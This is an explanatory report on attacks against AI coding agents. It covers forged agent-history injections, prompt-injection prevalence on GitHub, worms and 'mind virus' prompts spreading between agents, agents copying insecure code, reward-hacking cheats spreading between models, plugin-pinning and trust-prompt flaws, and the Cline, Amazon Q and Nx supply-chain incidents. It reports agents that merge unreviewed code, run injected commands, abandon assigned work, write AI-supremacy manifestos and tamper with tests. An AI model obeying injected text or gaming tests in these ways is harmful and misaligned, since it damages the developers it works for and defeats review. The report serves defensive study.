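In GitInject, newer models resisted pull request text that told the agent what to do. An attacker can also give the agent false information without changing its task. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues disguised an outsider's text as data the agent has reason to trust, such as a comment author's name or the record of the agent's own earlier steps.

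In one demonstration, a developer asks an agent to review a pull request and merge it if it looks good. The agent normally reads the description first and then fetches the code. Here the description contains a forged record that makes it appear the agent has already fetched the code and received a harmless change. The agent approves that change and merges the actual code without examining it. The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. In a second demonstration, the same three agents mistook an outsider's comment for a maintainer's advice and ran the harmful command it recommended.

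All three agents ask for permission before such actions by default, but this is weak protection because the agent describes the action according to its own mistaken belief. Claude Code's request to merge gave the pull request's number but did not indicate that the agent had never seen the actual code. The researchers did not test how real users respond, but people who accept 97% of permission requests would probably accept most of these. A branch rule that requires a second person's approval should be a better safeguard, as long as the developer's account cannot bypass it.

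The demonstrations show that the attack is possible on real products, but the study gives no success rate. To forge the record of earlier steps, an attacker must also know the format the agent uses internally. The researchers had to extract this format from the models, which they say may not always work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

The study does give success rates for simpler tests. When six models answered questions about data such as emails and GitHub comments, 31% to 43% of attacks got a model to return the attacker's false information. In simulated office tasks with GPT-5.2, attacks using disguised data succeeded in 49.1% of attempts, compared with 0.2% for ordinary injected instructions. Most of the defenses tested still let through 22% to 50% of the disguised data. One defense blocked all of it by strictly tracking where each piece of data came from,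 but this reduced the share of normal tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

The office tasks ran in AgentDojo, the simulator that missed ten of the fourteen working attacks in GitInject's comparison, so these rates can't be used to predict what would happen in a pipeline. The large gap between the two kinds of attack is more informative, because it shows that a model can become very good at refusing an outsider's instructions and still accept forged content as genuine.

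### How the developer's request changes the risk

What developers ask for also affects the outcome. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted data-stealing code in copies of 20 open-source projects and ran 1,920 sessions using Codex with GPT-5.4, which could act without asking permission. They varied the task, the phrasing of the request and the extra guidance given to the agent. The theft happened as soon as the agent ran the affected part of the project, so the attack didn't depend on persuading the agent of anything.

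| Task | Data stolen | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Running the tests was about five times as risky as fixing a bug. When fixing a bug, the agent worked more selectively and was less likely to run the planted code. The difference between testing and installing is harder to explain, because the agent opened the planted file less often when testing. The researchers think the agent treats test files as code to run and setup files as something to inspect. But they planted the code in test files for one task and in setup files for the other, so the type of file may explain some of the difference.

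The phrasing of requests mattered less. Very short, vague requests led to theft in 20.5% of sessions, compared with 25.8% for the standard wording. This difference is only weakly significant, given that the study compared three styles with the standard. The paper also explains it inconsistently, suggesting in one passage that the agent explored more thoroughly and found the planted code, and saying in another that it did less work. The second explanation fits the data better, since short requests didn't lead to more warnings and the agent completed fewer tasks, which makes vague requests a poor security measure.

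Adding security rules to the agent's guidance raised the share of sessions with a warning from 10.1% to 14.8%. The theft rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Warnings often came after the planted code had run. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the software pause the agent as soon as it raises a warning.

The choice of agent seemed to make a larger difference. Without extra guidance, thefts occurred in 22.6% of sessions with Codex, 7.7% with OpenCode using the same model, and 6.6% with Claude Code using Claude Sonnet 4.6. This isn't clear evidence that OpenCode and Claude Code are safer, because the study's inventory of runs lists task completion rates of 36.8% for Codex, 20.6% for OpenCode and zero for Claude Code. Either the agents with fewer thefts also did less work, or the measure of completion was unreliable.

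### How often attackers try

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) measured how common such attacks are outside the laboratory. They searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that agents can see but human readers cannot, and found 43 attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items. They found four more in the README files of two million popular projects.

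More than half of the attacks targeted agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run pipeline jobs. About one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project first. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None worked after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

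Most of the hidden text was notes that projects had left for their own agents. In ten projects, these notes included records of approvals or skipped checks. Anyone who can comment could fake such a record, so an agent that relies on one may accept an approval that nobody gave.

The rate of one attack in 3.3 million items suggests that most teams will rarely meet this kind of attempt. A given team's risk can't be read from that rate, because attackers choose their targets and busy projects receive far more text than quiet ones. The search also excluded private repositories, attacks written in visible text, and instruction files such as AGENTS.md, so there is still no count of attacks through instruction files, the route that worked best in GitInject.

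## Experiments on spread between agents that share a codebase

Most of the attacks described so far stop at the agent that reads the harmful text. If that agent could compromise colleagues' agents, and those agents could compromise others, one bad session might eventually affect a whole team.

An attacker can spread harmful text deliberately by including an instruction for each agent to pass it on, much as a computer worm copies itself between machines. Spread can also be accidental, when an agent imitates something harmful in the repository without being asked to. Warnings and filters may stop deliberate spread, because the text has to contain an instruction, but accidental spread involves no instruction to detect.

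### A team of six agents

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six coding agents to work on one project. Five of them took tasks from a shared list, wrote code, exchanged messages and kept private memory files. The sixth could only send messages. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, told it to convert the others to a cause. Each agent had thirty turns.

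Two of the causes, protecting whales and the welfare of AI systems, were fairly harmless. The other two were the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. To find persuasive wording, the researchers had a language model rewrite the sixth agent's prompt over several generations and kept the versions that spread best.

At the end, the researchers told the five agents that they were about to lose everything except their memory files. Another model then scored each file from 0 to 3 for support of the cause, and only a 3 counted as an infection. This is a strict test of whether an agent states support for the cause, but it doesn't measure damage to the project.

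AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. AI welfare spread with every model except DeepSeek, which failed to record it in memory. The researchers refined the harmful causes only on Gemini, after their attempts on Haiku kept failing, which put those causes at a disadvantage on some models.

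Some infected agents dropped their assigned work. A group running Haiku began writing software to translate whale calls. Gemini agents converted to AI supremacy wrote manifestos in shared files and created scripts to preserve the message, and some discussed "purging" colleagues who had not joined. But seriously harmful actions were rare, and only one trial in 20 went as far as a command aimed at the cloud service hosting the project.

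The researchers also varied which agents could message each other. When the infected agent could message all five colleagues, it did much of the converting itself. When it could message only one, which then had to persuade the rest, few agents became infected, and the idea usually didn't spread past that one colleague.

All six agents shared one sandbox and the same files, and they did not belong to different developers. As Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, an attacker who controls an ordinary agent in such a group already has access to the machine and gains little by converting the others. In Ana and Ben's team, converting Ben's agent would also give the attacker access to Ben's laptop and credentials. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether agents can persuade each other, but little about how an attacker with one developer's access would gain another's.

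### Longer chains and a short warning

The wording of the prompts may partly explain the weak spread through a go-between, since the researchers had refined them for the layout in which all the agents could talk to each other. In a separate experiment, they paired each infected agent with a new one that had its own sandbox. After each meeting, the agents lost their conversation and kept only their files. The researchers refined new prompts for these conditions, this time to spread actions, such as planting an advertisement or deleting a user's files. All four actions spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In a simplified version of the experiment, all four were still spreading after 20 meetings.

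An agent that stored the text in the file it loads at the start of every session infected its next partner 55% of the time. The rate was 17% when the text went into any other file, mostly because the agent never tried to pass it on. GitInject found a similar difference between instruction files and pull request text.

The researchers then added a short paragraph to the startup file that described mind viruses and told agents to refuse any request they were also told to pass on. The warning stopped the spread almost completely, and some of the warned agents persuaded infected partners to remove the virus. The researchers refined their prompts to get past the warning, but in more than 150 attempts on Haiku, no prompt spread beyond one meeting.

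That is impressive for one paragraph, although the researchers tested it only on pairs of agents, not on the six-agent coding team. It also relies on recognizing a request to spread, which nearly all of their successful prompts had to make openly.

### A worm among personal agents

Written rules gave much less protection in a second study, *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The team built a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a personal agent on its owner's computer and connects it to chat apps. They ran the attack in an isolated test network, where agents with separate settings shared simulated chat channels. They counted an attack as successful only if the receiving agent saved the harmful text in its startup settings, acted on it after a restart and passed it on.

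Of 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The most effective route was an extension that an infected agent recommended to others, which succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Even models that treated a stranger's message as suspicious often trusted an extension's setup instructions. Allowing up to three attempts instead of one raised DeepSeek-V3.2's infection rate from 54% to 78%.

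Zhang and colleagues also followed chains of up to five infections. The chains averaged 4.8 infections when they used extensions and 3.0 when they used direct messages. Agents reworded the messages as they passed them on, and the instructions gradually became vaguer and less commanding. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw the same drift, but their most successful prompts avoided it by asking for an exact copy. An attack that travels in a file doesn't have this problem, and one that travels in a repository wouldn't either.

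For the defenses, the researchers used four of the five models. Without any defense, 65% of attacks succeeded. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, and a rule to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%. Adding an explicit ban on changing the agent's own settings at an outsider's request brought it down to 37%. They then tested controls that don't depend on the model's judgment:

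| Control | Saved the harmful text | Acted on it | Passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on running commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting the commands an agent could run kept the attack from doing its intended damage on that agent's machine, but the agent still infected others. A team that watched only for suspicious commands could miss an agent infected in this way. The sandbox stopped both the damage and the spread because it discarded whatever the agent wrote during a session, including changes to its startup settings.

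The two studies reached different results on how far written warnings can be trusted. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap. The successful paragraph described the one thing a worm has to do, which is ask to be passed on, while the OpenClaw rules covered outside content and settings. The models also differed, and Zhang's attack could start again after a refusal. Neither study tested the other's wording, so a team should treat a warning as easy to add and probably useful, but not as a substitute for a control outside the model.

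### Why these agents differ from a software team

OpenClaw agents chat with strangers, and in the default settings used for the test they could change their own startup instructions without anyone's approval. Coding agents used by different people rarely communicate directly. They mostly influence one another through the repository, where people may review changes first. The test also used different models from the coding tools discussed earlier, with none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

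A software team is in one respect more exposed than the OpenClaw agents, because one merged line in AGENTS.md reaches every colleague's agent, whereas the worm had to succeed against each OpenClaw agent separately.

The sandbox would also be less effective because a coding agent's changes have to persist in the project folder, which normally contains the shared instruction file. A team could reproduce the sandbox's main protection by letting agents edit code but not instruction files, or by requiring a second person to approve changes to those files.

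Zhang and colleagues project that the worm would end up in about 95% of a network of 40,000 agents, even if all of them ran the most resistant model. The projection assumes that each infected agent approaches five others in every cycle and succeeds as often as in the laboratory. They accept that busy channels, platform filters and watchful owners would slow it down. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts up to March 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found about 2,000 meant to spread something, but no clear case in which agents kept the spread going among themselves. A few accounts had usually written most of the posts, and activity faded when those accounts stopped posting.

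### Agents that copy insecure code

Vulnerabilities can spread between coding agents by accident, without a chat channel, because agents routinely read existing code to learn a project's conventions. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that code is insecure. They did not tell the agents to copy it, and they planted no hidden instructions.

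In 96 tasks, an agent had to build a small web service, such as a task board, in a folder next to finished services that the new one did not depend on. When the neighboring services had security flaws, the share of solutions that were both correct and secure was on average 3.4 percentage points lower than for the same tasks in an empty project. When the neighboring services were secure, the share was 4.4 points higher. The effects are small, and for a single model the drop could be chance, but all three models moved in the same direction.

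The effect was much larger when the agent had to understand the surrounding code to complete the task. The researchers removed code from 20 places where real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg, had once had a memory-safety bug, and asked an agent to write the missing code. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was safe and one in which it was unsafe. Across five models, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower with the unsafe examples. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

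Those 20 tasks probably overstate the usual effect, because the researchers chose places with closely similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers also had no neutral version for comparison, so part of the gap may come from good examples helping rather than bad ones hurting. Still, the quality of the surrounding code affected all five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026, and the smallest gap was 25 points. In the six-agent experiment, by contrast, some models resisted the harmful ideas completely.

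The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake. For three of the models, the researchers asked the agent to review the insecure solution it had just written, and it identified the exact bug in 69.9% of cases. When they asked separately why it had written the code that way, it said in 76.5% of cases that it had followed similar code elsewhere. Yet agents rarely mentioned the danger unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its insecure solutions, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models never did.

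Instructions changed the size of the problem but did not remove it. When the researchers told agents to follow the project's style, as a team might well do in AGENTS.md, the gap grew to between 39 and 55 points, depending on the model. Telling agents to be careful with existing code, or reminding them about security in general, left gaps of 11 to 32 points. In the web tasks, telling them to be careful also made them learn less from good examples. Reviewing the code after it is written looks more promising, because the agents often found their own bugs, but Sun and colleagues did not test whether the agents would then fix them properly.

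### How harm can outlast the compromised session

Suppose an attacker uses Ana's agent to add a function that doesn't check its input properly, and Ben merges it. A week later the team discovers the compromise, ends the session and replaces Ana's credentials. If nobody notices the function, Ben's uncompromised agent may use it as a model for a new one, so the team may keep producing insecure code after the attacker has lost all access.

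Sun and colleagues tested one step of this process, not a long series. They did not study deliberately planted flaws, though they note that planting would exploit the same habit. The copied flaws were mostly of the same type as the originals, and unrelated flaws nearby had little effect. After a compromise, a team should therefore check the changes from the affected session and any later code that does a similar job.

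In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied whether copied harm grows or fades over many steps. They looked at a different fault, code that passes its tests by interfering with them instead of solving the problem. They trained small models until the models cheated in this way, then showed the resulting code to other models as examples from a teammate. The examples came from other tasks, so copying a solution outright would not have helped.

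With five examples from one of these cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 73.6% of its attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73.0%, Claude Opus 5 in 15.7%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. But GPT-5.5 cheated more often when its first attempt failed and it could try again, in roughly 15% to 25% of cases depending on the number of examples.

Hu and colleagues also work out when cheating will take hold among agents that learn from each other's passing code. While cheats are still rare, their share is multiplied at each step by

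R = kθ₁ / u₀

Here k is the number of earlier solutions an agent sees, θ₁ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u₀ is the chance that it passes the tests when none of them is a cheat. Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

Suppose an agent sees five solutions and has a 10% chance of copying a single cheat (both figures are invented). If it can solve 80% of tasks honestly, R is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.6, and the cheats fade as honest solutions crowd them out. If it can solve only 25%, R is 2, and the share of cheats doubles at each step. The experiments followed this pattern. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats, but on hard tasks, cheating sometimes persisted after the original cheating model had gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one type of cheat became more common along the chain, and the comments justifying it became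 more persuasive.

The formula does not apply directly to security flaws, since insecure code can also be an honest solution that passes every test. It does suggest that bad examples matter most where good ones are scarce. In Hu's experiments, a separate agent that checked each solution blocked most of the cheats but also rejected some honest work. Most checkers missed more cheats when told that the tests had passed, information that a reviewer normally sees on a pull request.

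### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies follows an attack from one developer's machine to another's through a repository with normal access rules. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*, a 2025 proof of concept from a security research blog, comes closer. It is designed so that a compromised agent adds harmful instructions to the repositories it can change, and another developer's agent encounters them after that developer updates their copy. HiddenLayer, a security company, describes a similar attack it calls CopyPasta, in which instructions hidden in project files reach other coding agents that read them. Worms have also appeared in real repositories. These demonstrations and incidents show that a route exists, but not how likely an attack on Ana's agent is to reach Ben's.

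To estimate those odds, researchers would need several developers with their own computers, accounts and credentials, using a mixture of agents on one repository. They would compromise one agent and count how many of the other developers' sessions then did something for the attacker. They would test attacks through instruction files, code and error messages separately, with and without a required second approval. Real reviewers would have to take part, because spread through the repository depends on what they approve.

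The trial should also continue after the researchers remove the compromised agent and restore its owner's credentials. Colleagues' agents might still follow the attacker's instructions, which would mean the team missed a file in its cleanup. They might instead only be repeating insecure code that the compromised agent wrote, in which case even a complete search for malicious instructions would find nothing.

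## Reported flaws in agent tools that teams share

When a whole team installs the same plugin, everyone depends on whoever checked it. In 2026 security researchers reported several flaws in which that check failed, or in which agents trusted a source that the whole team used. The reports concern named products and versions, so a team can check whether it uses any of them.

### Plugins that could change after review

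A plugin adds tools, instructions or commands to a coding agent. Developers often get plugins from a marketplace, a catalog that lists where the agent can fetch each one. A plugin's owner can change its code at any time, so a well-run marketplace pins the plugin to one exact version, using a 40-character identifier. One person can then review that version, and others can install it without repeating the review.

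In September 2026 the security company AIR reported that pinning a plugin to a specific version could fail to protect users of Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. They fetched plugins with Git, the program that records a project's history, and Git can interpret some names in more than one way. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use this ambiguity to supply different code while the pin still looked correct. The attacker could be a dishonest author or someone who had stolen a maintainer's account, and the attack could work even if the marketplace and its reviewer had made no mistakes.

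To fix the flaw, the agent must compare the code it fetched with the pinned version and stop if they differ. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes this as a one-line change. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages, reports that not every vendor has made it.

| Agent | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June |
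| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google is retiring it for most users |

Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 list nine changes, and none mentions the pin. Digital Matters also found no advisory from any of the four vendors and no entry in CVE, the public catalog of known flaws. A team that reads release notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to hurry. No real attack using the flaw seems to be publicly known.

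AIR writes that the mistake left millions of agents vulnerable, but its explanation suggests a smaller number. A marketplace could block the main version of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects the kind of name the attack needs. Plugins on GitHub were therefore probably safe in three of the four agents. Gemini CLI had a slightly different weakness, which this restriction doesn't address. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and it says that companies using them were not affected.

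Central control of plugins doesn't prevent shared exposure by itself. In Copilot's command-line version, an organization can choose plugins for everyone, and GitHub says individual developers can't switch them off. An unsafe choice could therefore expose even cautious developers.

Even a working pin covers only the plugin's own files. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin may connect to a remote MCP server, whose operator can change what the server sends to the agent without any commit, review or CI run. The team then has no fixed version to compare those responses with.

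### Programs that ran before the trust prompt

Many coding agents ask whether the user trusts a project before they start work in it. In September 2026, Manifold Security reported eight flaws that let a project run a program without the user's approval, in some cases before the agent asked this question. The flaws affected seven command-line agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, goose, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build.

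All seven trusted the project's Git configuration. Each copy of a repository has its own Git settings, and some of these can name a program for Git to run, for example to find changed files faster. An agent uses Git at startup to check the state of the project, and Git may then run the named program. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, reports that in Qwen Code this happened before the user had logged in. In Codex, the program ran outside the sandbox with the user's own privileges, according to the official description in Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*.

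According to the same description, Git doesn't copy these settings when someone clones a repository, the normal way to download one. The attacker has to deliver the project as ready-made files, perhaps in a zip archive or on a shared drive. This requirement greatly limits the danger, but Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) notes that most headlines left it out.

If Ana and Ben work from the same folder on a network drive, a compromised agent on Ana's laptop could use these flaws against Ben by changing the settings that his agent reads. It can't do this if they exchange code only through GitHub.

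By the time Manifold published its findings, OpenAI had fixed Codex in version 0.131.0, and goose and Cursor also had fixes. Anthropic had closed the main route in Claude Code 2.1.196, but Manifold found another that still worked in 2.1.252. Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build remained vulnerable. Digital Matters later recommended Claude Code 2.1.265 or newer but warned that one route was still unresolved.

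Digital Matters points out that a repository's own Git settings override the global ones, so Heaton's advice to turn off the main setting in the global configuration is not enough. It is safer to clone the project from its original source, or to inspect its Git settings before opening it with an agent.

Several people had found this weakness before. Microsoft fixed a similar flaw in its VS Code editor in 2021. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes one in Claude Code that Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.34. Sonar then found a second route, and Manifold later found that the original behavior had returned in version 2.1.193. Paddo's *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026) says that five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) records a related flaw in Codex's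 desktop app, which came up through the hacking contest Pwn2Own. If so many researchers found the same weakness, attackers could have found it too, although Heaton knew of no real attack.

### Project files that weakened the trust prompt

Other flaws involved files that an ordinary clone does copy. These flaws matter more to a team that works through GitHub, because one merged change can spread such a file to everyone on the team.

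Reported flaws in Claude Code could let a project interfere with the user's decision to trust it. In one flaw listed by GitLab, a project's settings file could redirect the agent's requests to an attacker's server. This could leak the user's API key, which gives access to the model at the user's expense, before Claude Code asked whether to trust the project. In another, described in OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), Claude Code applied the project's own permission settings before deciding whether to show that prompt.

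The third flaw let an attacker make a project appear to be part of a folder that the user had already trusted. The attacker had to know or guess where such a folder was, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026). Anthropic has fixed all three flaws, the last in version 2.1.84.

GitHub Copilot's command-line agent had a variant of the Git configuration flaw. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45033*, the harmful settings could sit in a second repository nested inside the project. A nested repository can be stored like any other folder, so colleagues may get it through an ordinary clone. GitHub fixed the flaw in version 1.0.43.

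Cursor's developers fixed another flaw of this general kind within three days in August 2026, then closed the report as "informative" and published no advisory (Mascellino, 2026, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*).

Datadog Security Labs found that once a user accepts a trust prompt, even one that works correctly, the project's files can start programs before the user types a request. Codex now requires separate approval for hooks, the commands a project sets to run automatically, but Datadog got the same result without using a hook.

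If an agent remembers a user's approval, it may also apply that approval to files added later. For example, Ben's approval on Monday may cover a configuration file that Ana's compromised agent adds on Thursday. This concern is realistic because a worm has already used agents' configuration files.

### Shared text and the reader's permissions

Attackers can also hide instructions in ordinary text that a team trusts. Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where teams store code, plan work and run pipelines. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reported that instructions hidden there could make a coding agent open sensitive data using the permissions of the developer running it. This is a press account, so it deserves less weight than a Microsoft advisory would.

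With this kind of flaw, the possible damage depends on whose agent reads the text. Suppose a contractor can write in one project but can't open any others. If the release manager's agent reads the contractor's text and follows a hidden instruction, it can open everything the release manager can. Microsoft could remove hidden text or make it visible, but that would not stop an agent from obeying visible text. David C recommends reducing the agent's permissions to those of the writer, which would limit the damage whether the instruction is hidden or visible.

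Tenet Security found a similar problem, which it called "agentjacking", in Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Software needs a key to send reports to Sentry. The key doesn't allow reading, and Sentry tells developers they can safely include it in public web pages. An outsider can therefore use the key to send a false report. When a developer later asks an agent to fix recent errors, the agent may mistake text in that report for Sentry's own repair advice.

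The public key was a sensible choice when only people read the reports, because a false report would mostly waste a developer's time. It became dangerous when teams connected agents that could act on the reports. In the CARI experiments, the attacker had to control a component that the team used, but anyone who finds the public key can attempt this attack.

Tenet tried the attack on more than 100 real targets. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that it succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It worked even when the agents had instructions to ignore untrusted data. The high rate is believable, since agents in the CARI experiments also very often obeyed live error messages.

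Tenet also counted 2,388 organizations whose keys could be used to send false reports. An organization is at risk only if someone there connects an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands, so the count is a poor measure of how many are in danger. Muncaster does not mention a fix from Sentry or any use of the method by criminals.

### When everyone relies on one check

In each case, people kept relying on someone else's reasonable decision after circumstances had changed. A reviewer approved one version of a plugin, but agents could install another. Sentry judged its public key harmless before agents began to read error reports. The people who relied on these decisions often could not see that anything had changed.

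Software can do some of the checking. It can compare a plugin with its pin at every installation, and it can prompt developers about a project again only when a file that can start programs has changed. Asking every developer to repeat every check would be a poor remedy, because teams share reviews to save time, and developers who already approve nearly every request would probably approve the extra ones too.

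Automatic comparison works only for content that should stay the same. Error reports and project discussions change constantly, so a team has to limit what an agent can do after reading them.

In the earlier example of twenty people who share one plugin, the main protection was control over what the team installs. Plugin4Shell could also defeat that control for all twenty at once, however carefully the team had chosen the plugin.

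### How far vulnerability reports can be trusted

A good report proves that a flaw existed in a particular version under particular conditions. Vendor advisories and CVE records usually state those conditions more precisely than news stories, but their severity scores need careful interpretation. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) gives one of the Codex flaws 9.8 out of 10, although the victim must open a repository prepared by an attacker. A team that never receives projects as ready-made files faces little risk from this flaw.

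The number of reports is also a poor way to compare products, because researchers tend to study popular agents and publish when they find something. Claude Code appears often here partly because Anthropic publishes advisories, while Cursor's August flaw got none. Manifold's study is more informative because it tested seven agents for the same weakness. It found the weakness in all of them, which suggests a common design mistake but doesn't show which agent is safest overall.

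The companies that find these flaws often sell protection against them, so they have a reason to exaggerate. AIR's post calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but it also describes AIR's earlier research on 925 agent skills, a kind of add-on, that attackers could hijack through the repositories behind them. The technical findings can still be sound, and OpenAI's public record of changes confirms that the company added the missing check to Codex.

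The lack of known attacks is mildly reassuring. As of December 1, 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590* listed no reported exploitation of a third Codex flaw in the same group. But a program that runs before the agent's first prompt may leave no trace in the session's history, so a team that checks only the history could miss an attack.

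## Attacks that spread through packages and repositories

Researchers found most of the flaws in shared agent tools before any known attacker used them, but the coding agent Cline was an exception. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of its command-line program, eight days after the company thought it had cut off the access needed to do so.

### How a stranger's issue could reach Cline's releases

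On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers added an agent to their CI pipeline to sort GitHub issues. The agent used Anthropic's Claude and could run commands. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into its prompt.

According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the issue-sorting agent could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change code. However, its job ran on the main branch, so it shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. Someone who took over the agent could use that cache to reach the nightly job's publishing credentials.

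Those credentials were meant for test versions of Cline, but they could also publish normal releases to every user. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the marketplaces for Cline's editor extension issue tokens to a publisher, and that Cline used the same publisher for its test and normal versions. The command-line program had a similar weakness on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, because both versions were releases of one package. Cline told Khan that maintainers had to approve normal releases, but that rule applied only inside the pipeline, and someone with the token could publish from anywhere.

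Adnan Khan, a security researcher, tested only the first step, on a copy of Cline's repository. In every attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 followed an instruction in the issue title and installed a package containing Khan's code. The code ran during installation, before the agent could inspect it. Khan did not tamper with Cline's real cache or take its credentials. He based his case for the later steps on Cline's public pipeline files and on a cache method that had worked in his earlier research. Cline agreed in its post-mortem that the whole chain was possible.

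In the GitInject experiments, by contrast, recent Claude models resisted instructions in the text of pull requests and issues. The results may differ because the title was inside Cline's own prompt.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1 and tried three more times to reach the company, but got no useful reply. Khan published the details on February 9. Cline removed the issue-sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The flaw had been open for 50 days, 39 of them after Khan's first report.

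### The release on February 17

Cline replaced its tokens for the two extension marketplaces but deleted the wrong npm token. The page its staff checked afterward left out the exposed token, so it showed no active tokens. On February 10 Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials, and forwarded the information to the company. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens. Testing whether the old token still worked would have been a better check than looking at a list.

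At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0. Its only change was that the installer also installed OpenClaw, the personal agent program from the AgentWorm experiments. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and then revoked the right token. The bad version was live for about eight hours.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Automated systems also download packages, so fewer than 4,000 people may have received the release. Likhith's employer, the security company StepSecurity, flagged it after 14 minutes, partly because it lacked the usual signed record of where it came from. But npm kept offering it for hours, so early detection helped only those who received the warning or had software that acted on it.

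Cline describes the added program, OpenClaw, as harmless, and AI Incident Database (2026) records that the company found no evidence of exposed user data. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous because it runs in the background with broad access to the computer. StepSecurity sells protection against such attacks, but the concern is reasonable because whoever published the release could have installed almost anything on those machines. Cline says its editor extensions, which have far more users, were never affected.

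How the attacker got the token is less certain than many accounts suggest. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed, but Khan writes only that the attacker presumably did. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly releases between January 31 and February 3, with traces typical of Khan's own public tool for testing cache attacks. Someone had probably tampered with the cache before the disclosure, but Khan could not tell whether they had entered through the issue-sorting agent.

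The February release was certainly tampered with, and the attack probably began with a manipulated agent. It likely went from an issue, through the shared cache, to a publishing credential. GitHub's June 2026 change to caches blocked outsiders from using the cache step.

### Two attacks in 2025

Attackers had already used coding agents in two supply-chain attacks the year before. In July 2025, someone added an instruction to Amazon's Q extension for the VS Code editor that told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker got into the extension's repository with a credential that had too many permissions, and Amazon then published the altered version, which remained available for about a week. Amazon said a syntax error had kept the harmful code from running. It revoked the credential and released a clean version.

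The following month, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. When a developer installed one, the malware ran the Claude, Amazon Q or Gemini command-line agent already on the machine and prompted it to look for secrets. The attackers were using these agents under the developer's identity, and had not tampered with them or hidden instructions in a document.

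The attack compromised 2,180 GitHub accounts and exposed 7,200 repositories, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*. The registry removed the malicious packages within hours, but the attackers could keep using stolen credentials until the owners revoked them. Malware can search for passwords without an agent, but an agent may have made the search more flexible because it can interpret unfamiliar files without a prepared list of places to look.

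### A stolen account and a Microsoft package

On May 19, 2026, attackers published three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft Python library. The library had about 417,000 downloads a month, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026).

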